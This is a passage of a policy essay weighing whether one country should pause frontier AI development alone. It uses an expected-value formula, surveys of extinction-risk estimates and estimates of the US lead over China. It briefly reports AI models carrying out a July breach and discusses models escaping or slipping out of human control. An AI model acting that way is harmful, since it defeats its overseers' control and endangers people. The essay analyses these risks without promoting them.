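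R also matters because a pause can't remove more risk than there is, and because leadership is worth less when survival is less likely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an extreme example. It models a leading country and a follower using assumed danger levels, most of which come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country reaches AI that surpasses the top human experts in every field. If the follower's programme also has to run its full course, the chance is 99 percent when both race and 94 percent when the leader pauses.

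How much a given drop in risk matters depends on the chance of survival without the pause. Cutting the risk from 99 to 94 percent raises the chance of survival from 1 to 6 percent. If q is 0.8 and q′ is 0.3, a pause that did this would be worthwhile at any L up to 1, but one that cut the risk from 25 to 20 percent would be worthwhile only if L were below about 0.12.

According to Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only on some combination of assumptions, one of which is that alignment is "highly doomed". For a country, that assumption is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a pause. At an R of 25 percent, a pause that removed three points of risk would be worthwhile if L were 0.05. If alignment were doomed no matter who built superintelligence, and the rival were certain to build it, R′ would be as high as R, and the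 country would accept the losses from pausing without reducing the risk.

#### Counting the whole of the risk

Some people who argue for a pause calculate its benefit by multiplying all of R by the value of the future. This is correct only if the pause reduces the risk to zero. In the example with L at 0.3, a pause that removed all the risk would beat racing by 0.085, but one that left a residual risk of 20 percent would do worse than racing by 0.073, so the error reverses the decision.

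*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which treats the AI race as a coordination failure, argues that if the usual estimates of existential risk are even roughly right, the "astronomical loss" from deploying an unsafe system outweighs even enormous competitive gains. It concludes that the race is irrational for everyone in it. The argument is a good reason for a mutual pause, but the loss may happen anyway if only one country stops.

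#### Treating the rival's victory as extinction

Opponents of pausing can make the opposite mistake by setting L at 1 without saying why. In the worked example, racing is then worth 0.6 and no pause can be worth more than 0.3, so evidence about how much safer a pause would make the world cannot change the result. With L at 0.05, a pause that cut the risk from 25 to 10 percent would be worth about 0.87, compared with 0.74 for racing.

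*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a warning about this kind of thinking from the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Taken literally, the phrase implies that L is above 1. Senator Ted Cruz made a milder version of the argument in September 2026, when he said, according to CBS News, that if there are going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American than Chinese. That preference makes sense if the robots obey their makers, but it hardly matters where they were built if nobody controls them.

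*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, identifies a related hidden assumption in the case for racing, that the harm from losing control of superintelligence would be smaller than the benefit of supremacy. The paper behind the essay, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), gives a safe win the value 1, a safe loss the value 1 − W and a loss of control the value −C. W measures the winner's advantage, and C can be larger than 1. On a scale that puts the catastrophe at 0, the paper's equivalent of L is W ÷ (1 + C). Even when the winner takes everything (W = 1), L is only 0.1 if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good (C = 9).

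They then calculate how large C must be for the leading country to do better by pausing while its rival races. In their model, a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pausing country that still wins has none. A lone pause therefore removes risk only if the pausing country still wins. If the winner takes everything, the countries are evenly matched and the stronger side usually wins, C must be at least about 8.9. If the leader would win 80 percent of the time when both race, about 2.9 is enough. A strong leader is more likely to win despite pausing, so its pause reduces the chance of catastrophe further, to about 8 percent, compared with about 12 percent for evenly matched countries.

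A government may have good reasons to choose a high L, for instance if it believes the rival would impose a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. It should state and defend those reasons, because when L is near 1 the result of the calculation depends almost entirely on them.

### What the formula leaves out

**Timing.** The formula gives a safe future the same value whether it arrives in three years or in thirty. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts what people now alive lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. If it raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would give people more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent. More people favour waiting than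 favour never building it, and Bostrom finds that waiting can be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk fast enough. Very fast progress favours an earlier launch because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress does too because the extra time achieves little.

At that rate, about 62 million people die in a year, less than one percent of those alive. Taking one percent off the value of pausing would lower the break-even R′ in the mild example from about 23 to about 22 percent. The loss is smaller still if the rival builds safe superintelligence in the meantime and shares its medicine.

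The timing of a pause also affects R′. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), knowledge from early safety research protects every later model, but later research may be more productive because there are stronger models to study. A late slowdown can also do harm. In the two-country model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly limit on the leader's own risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows down when its models are most dangerous and the follower has time to reach the same level with weaker safety.

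The formula treats the choice as final, but a country may learn something during a pause and change its mind. *Pause from behind losing heroically* points out that a rational leader cannot expect to find that the danger is worse than it thought, because if it did, it should already have raised its estimate. Learning can still be valuable, because the country can act differently depending on what it finds.

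Suppose that R is either 5 or 45 percent, with equal probability, and that the rival alone would cause half as much risk. With L at 0.3, racing is worth 0.705 and pausing for good is worth 0.691, so racing is slightly better. A third option is a short pause that reveals the true risk but lowers the country's chance of ending up ahead from 80 to 70 percent if it resumes. The country then resumes if the risk is 5 percent and stays paused if it is 45 percent. This plan is worth about 0.738, more than either fixed policy, but it works only if a few months of research can reveal that much and the government would act on the answer.

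A rival that sees the pause might stop too, or speed up. If it stops, the pause becomes mutual, which changes both the risk and the chance of leadership. The value of pausing is therefore an average over the rival's possible responses, weighted by their probability. If a pause narrowly fails when the rival is assumed not to react, even a modest chance that the rival would follow could change the result. This is especially true of a conditional pause, which gives up less if the rival carries on.

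**Correlated risks.** R′ depends heavily on whether the two countries' programmes would fail for the same reasons. Suppose each programme has an independent 13.4 percent chance of killing everyone. The combined risk is then 25 percent, and a pause by one country reduces it to 13.4 percent. In the worked example, that reduction makes the pause worth its cost if L is 0.05 but not if L is 0.3. If a single unsolved problem would instead make both programmes fail, stopping one of them does not reduce the risk.

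*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes a similar assumption. In its model, only the winner's AI matters and each side is equally likely to build a safe one, so R′ equals R. Pausing while a rival keeps building is therefore never worthwhile unless doom is certain. The author accepts in the discussion that this changes if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, because pausing alone can then be the better choice over a range of high risks.

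The formula also divides the surviving futures into two groups, those where the country leads and those where it doesn't, so a single L has to average over narrow and crushing defeats. A country slightly behind might keep much of its influence, and *Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that even a "second-rate" superintelligence could be extremely useful to its owner.

### Using the formula when the probabilities are guesses

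Nobody can measure R or R′ as an insurer measures the risk of fire, but a government can use the formula to calculate how low R′ would have to be for a pause to be justified, and then ask whether a pause could plausibly achieve that. With R at 25 percent and L at 0.3, for instance, the threshold is about 11 percent. Suppose advisers disagree over whether a pause would leave a residual risk of 5 or 20 percent. Because the formula is linear in R′, the government can average the two figures, weighted by its confidence in each. A pause is then justified if the government is at least 62 percent confident in the lower figure. With L at 0.05, both figures are below the threshold, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision.

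Varying R and R′ separately is a mistake, because both are probably high if alignment is hard and probably low if it is easy. Combining the highest guess for one with the lowest guess for the other produces cases that few people believe in. It is better to estimate what share of the risk the pause would remove. With L at 0.05, the share it must remove to be worthwhile is about 23 percent if R is 10 percent, about 8 percent if R is 25 percent, and less than 3 percent if R is 50 percent. An adviser who is confident that a pause would remove a quarter of the risk can therefore recommend it without settling on a value for R within that range.

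*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes a stricter approach to a related unknown, the productivity of safety research. Gan counts a promise as a guarantee only if it would hold at every level of productivity the regulator cannot rule out. In the paper's scenario, keeping the monthly risk below a ceiling requires at least 17 months of work even if all computing power goes to safety research, and the deadline for finishing development is 30 months. A promise to meet both the ceiling and the deadline therefore fails if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. A government could test a pause in the same way, by finding the least favourable assumptions under which it is still worthwhile.

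But a worst-case test has to cover both policies, because demanding a guarantee from only one prejudges the question. At worst, pausing leaves the risk unchanged and the rival takes over, while racing leads the country to build the system that kills everyone.

#### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Another difficulty is that if the future is valuable enough, almost any change in risk seems to settle the matter. *Pausing AI is positive expected value* compares rushing to superintelligence by 2034, with a 50 percent chance of a good outcome, to pausing until 2100, with a 70 percent chance. It values the good outcome at 10²⁶, which is so large that 66 more years of present-day suffering hardly affect the result. The calculation correctly uses the difference between the two probabilities, but with a value that large, raising the chance of a good outcome by one in a billion would still be worth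 10¹⁷.

Critics object that such reasoning would let wild speculation determine policy. Anyone could justify a claim on a government's whole budget by describing a large enough disaster and claiming a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

Advocates of a pause can fairly reply that the risks they have in mind are not tiny, since many people who build frontier AI put them at 10 percent or more. But they also need to show that the drop from R to R′ is not tiny. If the risk is 25 percent and one country's pause would change it by a millionth of a percentage point, the argument for that pause still depends on a tiny probability.

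Vast stakes also favour pausing less than they seem to. If the future is worth 10²⁶ and a rival's victory would permanently destroy 5 percent of it, the loss is 5 × 10²⁴. The size of the future multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. It matters only if one thinks that a rival's victory would do limited harm, perhaps lasting a few generations, while extinction would destroy the whole future. L might then be one in a hundred million. In the worked example, the pause would be worthwhile if it removed about four billionths of the probability of extinction, and nobody can tell whether a pause would lower the risk by that much or raise it.

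A government can guard against this by checking whether the pause is still justified with moderate values and a drop in risk large enough for evidence to support. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* shows how much the result depends on the values chosen. In its model, if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, a country should prefer a mutual pause to building alone once the risk exceeds 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and larger ratios can bring it as close to zero as one likes.

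## Estimating how much risk one country's pause removes

Many researchers have published estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone, but far fewer have estimated how that chance would change if one country paused and its rival did not. A government needs the second estimate before it pauses alone.

### Estimates of the risk of carrying on

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues. GPT-4 was the strongest public model at the time. Most respondents answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

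| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could ruin humanity, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first, yet the median answer for it was twice as high. Different people answered each question, but the gap suggests that wording alone can move the result by several points. Grace and colleagues mention a much larger gap in another study, where college graduates' answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked.

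Individual researchers tend to give higher numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within three decades, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. He has also said that anybody who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He also said that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

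In the exchange with Habryka that Mowshowitz reprinted in autumn 2026, Scott Alexander gave 25 percent as his "unconditional p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Some people use the term for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Alexander did not give a definition or a date with his figure.

Irving (2026) gives the highest of these estimates in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay TIME published on October 3. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, believes there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, and that actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. He says the figure is not precise. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* quotes him explaining that some years ago he settled on a range of 10 to 90 percent, did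 not trust himself to narrow it, and decided that the honest course was to take the middle.

Professional forecasters have been much less worried. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes an earlier study of 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and other experts. They put the chance of AI causing extinction by the end of the century at 0.38 percent. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks they are probably closer to the truth, but that predictions that vary so widely reveal little about the world.

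Forecasters who do well on ordinary questions may do less well on AI. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, forecasters gave AI only a small chance of soon solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, until AI solved it. This is some evidence that they underestimate how fast AI improves, but it isn't evidence that a very capable AI would kill anyone. AI researchers know the technology, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them have had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who have thought more about the risks give higher estimates. Studying the risks may make people more worried, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them.

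### Why these figures do not measure a saving

An unconditional estimate averages over everything that governments and companies might do, including stopping. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25 percent also sees a one-in-four chance of a lasting worldwide halt that would remove the danger. Their estimate without such a halt is then 33 percent. So these figures may not even equal R, the risk if the country races.

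These estimates also don't show who is expected to cause the catastrophe. Soares writes in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth dies. Someone who agrees has an R well above Hinton's but may expect less benefit from an American halt than someone who thinks the danger is moderate and that careful work could remove it.

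The survey asked respondents what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so their answers don't cover a pause by one country. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 38 percent faster progress and 27 percent the current speed.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under an internationally coordinated halt, medium if countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, and high under either a US government race or light regulation of private companies. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Their scenarios don't include a halt by one country alone, and they list how international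 a halt must be, and by when, among the questions that still need research.

Alexander came closer to a comparison when he told Habryka that a really good version of Plan C, his fallback in which careful companies build a lead and then use it to work on safety, would have a better than 90 percent chance of working. He assumed that the risk in such a world would be a little less than half of his usual estimate of 25 percent. The implied reduction in risk is around 15 percentage points, but most of it can't be credited to a pause, because he was comparing a well-executed plan that includes racing at first with the average of everything he expects to happen.

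Even a small reduction in risk would matter. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, points out that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation. Intuitive estimates of the risk with and without a pause are too imprecise to show a difference that small. It is better to ask how a pause in one country would change what gets built, when, and by whom.

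### Delay, research and fewer projects

The most direct effect of a pause is to delay dangerous systems. If the United States is twelve months ahead and its rival's speed does not change, an American halt can delay the first such system by at most twelve months, however long the halt lasts, because the rival will have built one by then.

In the comments on Mowshowitz's May 2025 post *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Thane Ruthenis considers the argument that American companies should stay ahead because they are more careful or easier to reform. Ruthenis would rather have three more years before human-level AI than bet on such "fringe possibilities". But if the American lead is twelve months, an American halt would delay human-level AI by three years only if the rival also slowed down.

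Safety researchers can use the time a pause provides. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks strategies by how much time they secure. Strong international cooperation could provide ten years, and action by the US government one to three. A leading company using only its lead over competitors would have two to nine months, and would aim to hand safety work over to AI systems quickly, in a possibly "janky" way. A national pause by a country about a year ahead is therefore closer to the US government plan than to the international one.

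The research then has to reach whoever builds the dangerous system. If the pausing country restarts before the rival catches up, its own developers can apply what they have learned. If it stays halted, the research helps only if the rival's developers have access to it, find that it works on their models and accept any delay or expense it causes. The pausing country can publish its results, but it cannot make the rival's developers use them. A pause that ends before the rival catches up is therefore more likely to reduce risk through research than an unconditional stop, even though the unconditional stop is more cautious at home.

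When the pause starts also affects how much the researchers achieve. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* discusses a leader with a limited lead that must choose when to slow down. Stopping as soon as smarter systems might be uncontrollable avoids some danger at that stage. But the roadmap favours accepting some early risk of losing control, because that leaves more time to make the later handover to AI safe.

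A halt also reduces the number of projects that could go wrong. Every effort to train a more capable model brings some chance that the model escapes, that its makers misjudge it or that somebody steals it. An American halt would remove those risks for new American models, but existing models would stay in use and Chinese projects would continue. As the earlier example of correlated risks showed, this lowers the total risk only if the projects could fail for different reasons. Accidents such as July's breach at Hugging Face probably depend on the particular company and test, but a general inability to control superintelligence would not depend on who built it.

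### How much followers depend on the leader

The delay would be longer if the rival needs American progress to advance. *America First*, an essay written soon after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, points out a tension in the usual case against slowing down. Opponents warn that China will overtake a paused America, but some of them also attribute Chinese progress to copying American models. If they are right about the copying, followers may be unable to take the lead once there is nothing new to copy.

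A halt could gain more time if the rival's speed comes partly from following the United States. Suppose that dangerous AI is a year of American progress beyond today's frontier, and that the rival is a year behind. If the United States continues, dangerous AI arrives in one year. If it halts and the rival keeps its speed, dangerous AI arrives in two. But if half of the rival's speed comes from following, the rival still reaches today's frontier in a year, because it can copy existing models, and then needs two more years to cover the remaining distance alone. Dangerous AI then arrives in three years, so the halt delays it by two years instead of one.

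The evidence on how much followers copy is thin. *America First* relies mostly on posts on X and describes its conclusion as speculation. The essay treats it as certain that Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, borrows something from American models. It also credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that are now central to American designs. The American government's accusations of distillation concern whether copying takes place and give little indication of how fast Chinese developers would move without it. Buterin finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously.

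The Chinese model Kimi K3 shows how close a follower can get. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #177 Part 2* that it scored 57 on an index of model capability, three points behind the best American model, though he presumes that the score overstates its abilities. A narrow gap could mean that copying is easy, but it could also mean that Chinese researchers are very good.

People disagreed in the same way about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American developers in early 2025. Ruthenis argued that China is a "fast follower" and that DeepSeek had only reverse-engineered and optimised others' inventions. Another commenter, sanxiyn, replied that DeepSeek's main model had an innovative design, and that its founder had set out to overcome a Chinese reluctance to innovate. Both could be right about different parts of the work. But a company that can find its own improvements would soon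 make further progress after American releases stopped.

A rival may also depend on the pausing country for chips. Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that American export controls had slowed Chinese companies, which had stayed only somewhat behind largely because following is much easier than leading. A pause would remove that advantage once they caught up. The controls would have to stay in place, however, because if American developers stopped buying chips for new training runs and the spare chips reached the rival, the pause could speed up the rival's progress.

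*America First* proposes measuring what proportion of each new model from outside the United States derives from the public capabilities of American ones. A government would learn a lot from this figure, but should not treat it as an estimate of how much a pause would slow a rival. Developers may copy because it costs less than doing their own research, and could do more of that research if they had to, in which case the figure would overstate their dependence. A more direct test would compare how fast followers progressed before and after they lost access to new American models.

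Such a test wouldn't require a pause. If followers learn mainly from released models, American companies could slow them by releasing less while continuing to develop in private, and *America First* suggests that this might even preserve the American lead. So slowing followers counts fully in favour of a pause only if the alternative is to keep both developing and releasing models. If the alternative is to develop in private, the case for a pause has to rest on the development it stops in the United States.

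### Whether the rival would be less careful

If the leading country stops, another will eventually take the lead, and its developers may take greater risks. Suppose, for illustration, that only the first superintelligence matters, that an American one would carry a 20 percent risk of killing everyone and a Chinese one 30 percent, and that the United States has an 80 percent chance of getting there first. The risk from racing is then 22 percent. If the United States stops permanently, the risk rises to 30 percent, unless the extra time makes the Chinese system safer. For the pause to reduce the overall risk, the extra time would have to cut the Chinese system's risk by more than a quarter, to below 22 percent.

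The result in this example depends entirely on the ten-point difference between the two countries, and the evidence for that difference is weak. The American record is mixed at best. American models carried out the July breach, and one of Anthropic's senior safety researchers says the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. Xi Jinping gave a speech on AI in Shanghai in July 2026, which Mowshowitz summarises as favouring openness and opposing loss of control. A leader's speech is poor evidence of what developers do, but this one makes it harder to assume that Beijing is indifferent to that risk.

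Hanania asks in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* why a state so willing to suppress potential harms, including video games that might offend public morals, is not already trying to slow AI research. Perhaps Chinese officials think the danger is small or distant. They may also fear falling behind, as American officials do. The first explanation would support the claim that a Chinese lead is more dangerous than an American one, but the second would mean only that China is behaving like the United States.

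American and Chinese developers differ more clearly in what they do with finished models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough computing power can run and modify it. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the risk from malicious users, such as those seeking help with biological weapons. While closed American models are ahead, the weights of the most capable systems are not public. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones kept publishing weights, the most capable model in the world might be free to download. That would be a serious drawback of pausing even if Chinese researchers trained their models just as carefully, though Beijing could remove it by restricting publication once models became dangerous enough.

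A halt might also make the rival's workforce more reckless. In the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicts that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories in countries that had not paused, or work for illegal laboratories at home that used hardware abroad. Frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a secret domestic project difficult for now, but emigration is harder to prevent. Its effect depends on whether the rival is short of researchers or chips, since extra researchers add less to a programme that already has too few chips.

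### Chips and ideas that build up during a halt

Belrose also warns of an "overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, and when it ends developers can use all the accumulated improvement at once. Capabilities then jump, and researchers have less time to notice and correct mistakes than they would with steady progress. At the rate Belrose uses, the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty.

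Over the short pauses a country is most likely to try alone, the same rate gives much smaller increases, about 15 percent after six months and 32 percent after a year. The stock of chips could grow faster than that if companies kept building data centres, and methods would also improve if researchers could run small experiments. This is a reason to take seriously the stricter version of Irving's design, which halts small-scale capability research as well as large training runs.

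Advocates usually reply that a government can lift a pause gradually. Belrose agrees that this would help but doesn't think it would solve the problem, because developers would still have better hardware at each stage than they would have had without the pause. A gradual restart is especially difficult after a unilateral pause, since a country that resumes because its rival has caught up will want to use all its chips immediately.

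The overhang has a strategic benefit, however. If stored-up chips and ideas let a country recover quickly, it loses less of its position by pausing. Arguing that the restart would be explosively fast is therefore inconsistent with arguing that the lost lead would be gone for good. The faster someone expects the restart to be, the more they should worry about its danger and the less about losing the lead.

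### Whether safety research stalls

Belrose's other main objection is that alignment research advances through feedback. Researchers try a method on a real model, see what goes wrong and correct it. A pause would confine them to existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4 or weaker. As evidence, Belrose cites the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. Belrose thinks this work at best did little to show how to align powerful AI.

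This objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Buterin contrasts the chatbots of 2024 with the systems that proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and, as Amodei argues, researchers can learn far more from the newer systems. There must be a limit to what anyone can learn from a fixed set of models, but researchers are unlikely to reach it within a few months.

During a unilateral pause, developers abroad would keep building new models. If the rival publishes its weights, safety researchers in the pausing country could study its latest systems without training any of their own, although open releases also increase the danger from malicious users. The researchers would lose access to new models if the rival stopped publishing, which it might do as soon as its models were the best in the world.

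The objection is stronger against a longer pause, and some supporters want a long one. Barnett and Scher think that learning to resume safely could take decades of dedicated research. An American halt might gain a year or so against an undeterred rival. If Barnett and Scher are right, that is far too little time, and the rival would build superintelligence with the safety problem still unsolved. They prefer an international halt, which fits their estimate much better than a unilateral one.

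Belrose also disagrees with them about the size of the danger. Belrose argues in the essay that developers can inspect and adjust every part of a neural network during training, which they cannot do with a human brain, so aligning AI should be easier than raising children. If so, R and R′ are both low and a pause can remove little risk. The July breach counts against this confidence, because OpenAI had complete access to the internals of the models involved and still did not prevent the attack.

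### Other dangers that AI might reduce

Delaying advanced AI also delays any help it could give against other threats to humanity, such as engineered pandemics. The added risk depends on how large those threats are. If together they carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and advanced AI would halve it, a one-year delay would add 0.05 percentage points of risk. That is far less than the several points a successful pause might remove, but it could outweigh the benefit of a pause that achieved almost nothing.

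AI also contributes to some of the same threats. A Noahpinion post describes an angry teenager using superintelligent AI to design a lethal virus and order it from a laboratory, and argues that slowing AI would probably help. Many biologists doubt that even a superintelligent AI could design such a virus without much better data. Barnett and Scher expect biological weapons to remain easier to build than to defend against. If they are right, more capable AI would increase pandemic risk before reducing it, and a delay would give governments time to secure laboratories and stockpile protective equipment.

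### When the residual risk falls and when it rises

The table extends the earlier example, in which only the first superintelligence matters and an American halt is permanent, to show how these considerations combine. An American system again carries a 20 percent risk and would have an 80 percent chance of coming first. The table varies how dangerous a Chinese system would be without extra research, and how much of that danger the time gained by the pause removes.

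| Risk from the rival's system without extra time | Risk if both race | Residual risk if the extra time removes a tenth | Residual risk if it removes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (equally careful) | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 30% (less careful) | 22% | 27% | 15% |

One country's pause would greatly reduce the risk only if the delay produced useful safety research and the rival's developers received the results and were willing to use them. This is most plausible if followers depend so heavily on American releases that the halt gains two or three years, and if researchers can largely solve alignment in that time. Followers may depend that heavily, but nobody in these debates who argues that they do has produced more than rough estimates.

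If the rival hardly slows down, the delay is no longer than the lead, and a reduction of a tenth is more plausible than a reduction of half. The remaining risk is then slightly lower if the rival is about as careful as the United States. If the rival is clearly less careful, the world is in more danger than it would be with racing, even with the same modest gain in safety. An overhang would raise the risk further if the pausing country later restarted in a hurry.

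The second row of the table mostly does not apply to a lead-spending pause, because the pausing country still expects to build the first superintelligence and can itself apply the research. Such a pause can therefore reduce risk even if the rival is reckless and ignores everything the country publishes, but only if the country knows how far ahead it is and restarts in time.

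## Estimating what the pausing country loses

What a country loses by pausing alone depends on how long its lead was, whether its rival can keep up its pace without a leader to follow, and how much falling behind would harm the country.

### The size of the lead

Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks capability with a single index, finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on that index and the best Chinese models about 145.3, a difference of 8.7 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that difference is equivalent to about seven and a half months.

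Measurements from 2026 disagree about whether Chinese AI is falling further behind American AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind and thinks the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has barely changed. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by the middle of 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

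In October, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed US models by only 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from 9 percent in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That percentage doesn't measure how far behind they are in time. DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, and when the top models score this close together, a two-point gap can represent several months of progress. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap might grow to nine months as the United States restricted chips and copying.

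These comparisons mostly cover released models. American companies often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush to release theirs, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the measured lead. A reasonable middle figure for the lead is seven months for released models and nine months when unreleased models are included.

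### Computing power

The American advantage in computing power is much larger, though estimates vary. The Mint opinion column *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at about seven to one. According to ChinaTalk, the leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's figure compares developers rather than countries, which may explain part of the difference.

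The United States also has the advantage in new chips, as long as it does not sell them to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking.

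China has more electricity than the United States. It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States, according to The Freedom Frequency. But Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power cannot make up for China's shortage of chips and memory, and that a slowdown would not end that shortage.

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which would mean three and a half to seven months per doubling. The conversion is rough, but it helps in comparing a pause with other policies that affect the lead.

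### How fast the rival would catch up

The measured lead is only about half of those 13 months, because Chinese developers catch up partly by following American ones. The Institute for Progress attributes six and a half months to distillation, and ChinaTalk suspects that all forms of following together account for slightly more. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft starts from a smaller lead of three to six months, which he thinks could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore want governments to ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

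The table gives rough estimates for a complete American halt that begins with a seven-month lead. A month here means a month of progress at the recent American pace.

| Length of the pause | China keeps its speed throughout | Copying takes China only to the American level | China moves at half speed once level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | US 1 month ahead | US 1 month ahead | US 1 month ahead |
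| 1 year | China 5 months ahead | Level | China 2.5 months ahead |
| 3 years | China 29 months ahead | China 22.5 months ahead | China 14.5 months ahead |

If China keeps its speed, 12 months of progress erases a seven-month lead and puts it five months ahead. The middle case assumes that following can put China up to six and a half months ahead of where its own work would, so on its own work alone China would be 13.5 months behind today's frontier. Copying brings China level with that frontier after seven months but no further. China then stays level until 13.5 months into the pause, when its own work catches up and it pulls ahead. The last case keeps the earlier assumption that half of China's speed comes from following.

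Some people in the Chinese industry expect the gains from copying to run out in this way. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reasoned that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass the leader. Still, a complete stall is unlikely, because a developer that has copied a strong model can use it to speed up its own research. The middle case therefore probably understates what the pausing country loses.

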